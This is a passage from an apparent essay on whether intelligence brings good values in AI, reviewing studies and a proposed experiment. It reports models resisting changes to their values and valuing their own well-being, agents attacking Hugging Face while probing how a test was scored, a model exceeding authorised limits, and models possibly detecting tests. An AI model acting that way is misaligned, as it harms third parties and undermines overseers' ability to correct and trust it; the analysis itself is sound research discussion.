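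Del Pinal and colleagues' Virtuous and Subordinate models likewise started from the same model but behaved differently after different training. These results support the orthogonality thesis for systems of today's ability and extend Dung's point from game-playing AIs to language models.

*Emergent Misalignment* suggests that teaching a model one bad habit can make it behave worse in general, so the effects of teaching it good habits might spread too. A model trained on human writing may associate honesty with concern for people, which would make good values easier to instil than if developers had to teach each one separately. But a small mistake in training could then also do wide damage.

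### Preferences and mistakes in larger models

A more capable model might have more definite preferences without having better ones. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking models many times which of two outcomes they preferred. The researchers then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their method, each outcome A has an average value μ<sub>A</sub> and a variance σ<sub>A</sub>², which measures how much the model wavers about it. The chance that the model prefers A to B is

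Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A has an average value of 2, B has an average value of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They were more opposed to having their values changed, which resembles goal-content integrity.

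People would not welcome some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. Greater consistency had not removed these preferences, and a model with consistently cruel preferences would also have done well on the consistency test.

The models had to choose between short descriptions of outcomes but did not have to act on their choices. Someone forced to choose between two options may pick one without caring much about either, and a model's answers may change with the wording. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. So developers can change the consistent preferences of a large model, at least for now.

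If models were becoming steadily more coherent, their failures might look increasingly like the pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and dividing their errors into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. It calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A paperclip maximiser's failures would be nearly all bias, because it would keep pushing events in the same direction.

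Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments. They conclude that making models larger is unlikely to remove incoherence on its own.

Incoherence is easy to misread because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while total error falls. In a made-up example, a small model has 9 units of error from bias and 9 from variance, while a large one has 1 and 3. The large model's incoherence is 75%, compared with 50% for the small one, although it has less error of both kinds.

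*The Hot Mess of AI* is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can be consistent when it compares two sentences and erratic over several hours of work. Together, the papers suggest that "single-minded maximiser" is a poor description of how present systems behave on long tasks. This is only moderately reassuring, because an erratic system with access to power stations or laboratories could still cause a disaster.

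### Two incidents in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated why the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In findings published that August, it concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored.

This looks like real harm without malice, as in Hawking's example of the engineer and the anthill. The agents had probably learned from human writing that people object to such break-ins, so they probably did not lack moral knowledge. But a test of hacking skill is an unusual setting, and some agents may have treated everything they encountered as part of the exercise. METR also inferred their motives partly from their written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced their choices.

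The other incident was OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, which Reuters reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the company's tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had good reason to want a well-behaved product, so the case suggests that a leading developer can still fail to get the conduct it wants from a new model. It also suggests that testing can catch some failures before release.

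Neither incident shows that greater intelligence caused the bad behaviour, because training that rewards finishing a task could make a system ignore limits whatever its intelligence. The incidents also don't show what a superintelligence would do. Optimists can argue that a wiser agent would have understood why the limits mattered, and pessimists that a more capable one would have got further and hidden its behaviour better. Neither incident tested whether the systems would kill people to achieve their aims.

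### How to separate intelligence from training

Researchers could test the confound by varying ability and training independently. They would train models of several sizes on the same text, then make three copies of each. One copy would learn only to follow instructions, from examples with no moral content. The second would also receive safety training. The third would learn to pursue a goal that conflicts with people's interests, such as raising a factory's output whatever happens to its workers.

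The researchers would then measure three things separately. They would measure ability with ordinary science and coding tests, and moral competence with questions about what people consider wrong and why. To measure conduct, they would put each model in charge of something in a sealed simulation, where it could do better at its task by harming people and where nobody appeared to be watching.

The table gives invented rates of harmful acts. The first column of numbers is for a small model, and the others are for a large model under three different assumptions about what intelligence does:

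| Training | Small model | Large, if intelligence brings restraint | Large, if intelligence makes no difference | Large, if intelligence strengthens what training taught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Safety training | 10% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| Harmful goal | 60% | 25% | 60% | 85% |

Nearly all publicly available models belong in the middle row. There, the rate would fall from 10% to 3% in large models whether intelligence brings restraint or only makes safety training work better. These explanations differ only in the other two rows. If intelligence brings restraint, large models should behave better even without safety training and be harder to corrupt.

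The experiment would still be hard to interpret, because even the copies trained only on instructions would have learned from millions of pages by people who think murder is wrong, and their restraint might come from that text. Researchers could train another set of models on text with as much moral discussion as possible removed. But so much writing involves people judging one another that removing it all might leave a model that understood very little about human beings, and its lower ability would confuse the comparison again.

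Larger models might also behave well because they are better at detecting that the simulation is a test, which would produce the results that the optimists expect. To check for this, researchers would need to vary how realistic the simulation seems and look inside the models for signs that they had detected the test.

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Li and Shirado made one model think longer without changing its training, and Betley and colleagues kept the starting model the same and changed its training. Doing both at once, at several model sizes, would show how intelligence and training interact across the range of models that researchers can build. A trend that held for every model in the experiment could still change in a superintelligence, particularly one so powerful that nobody could punish or correct it.
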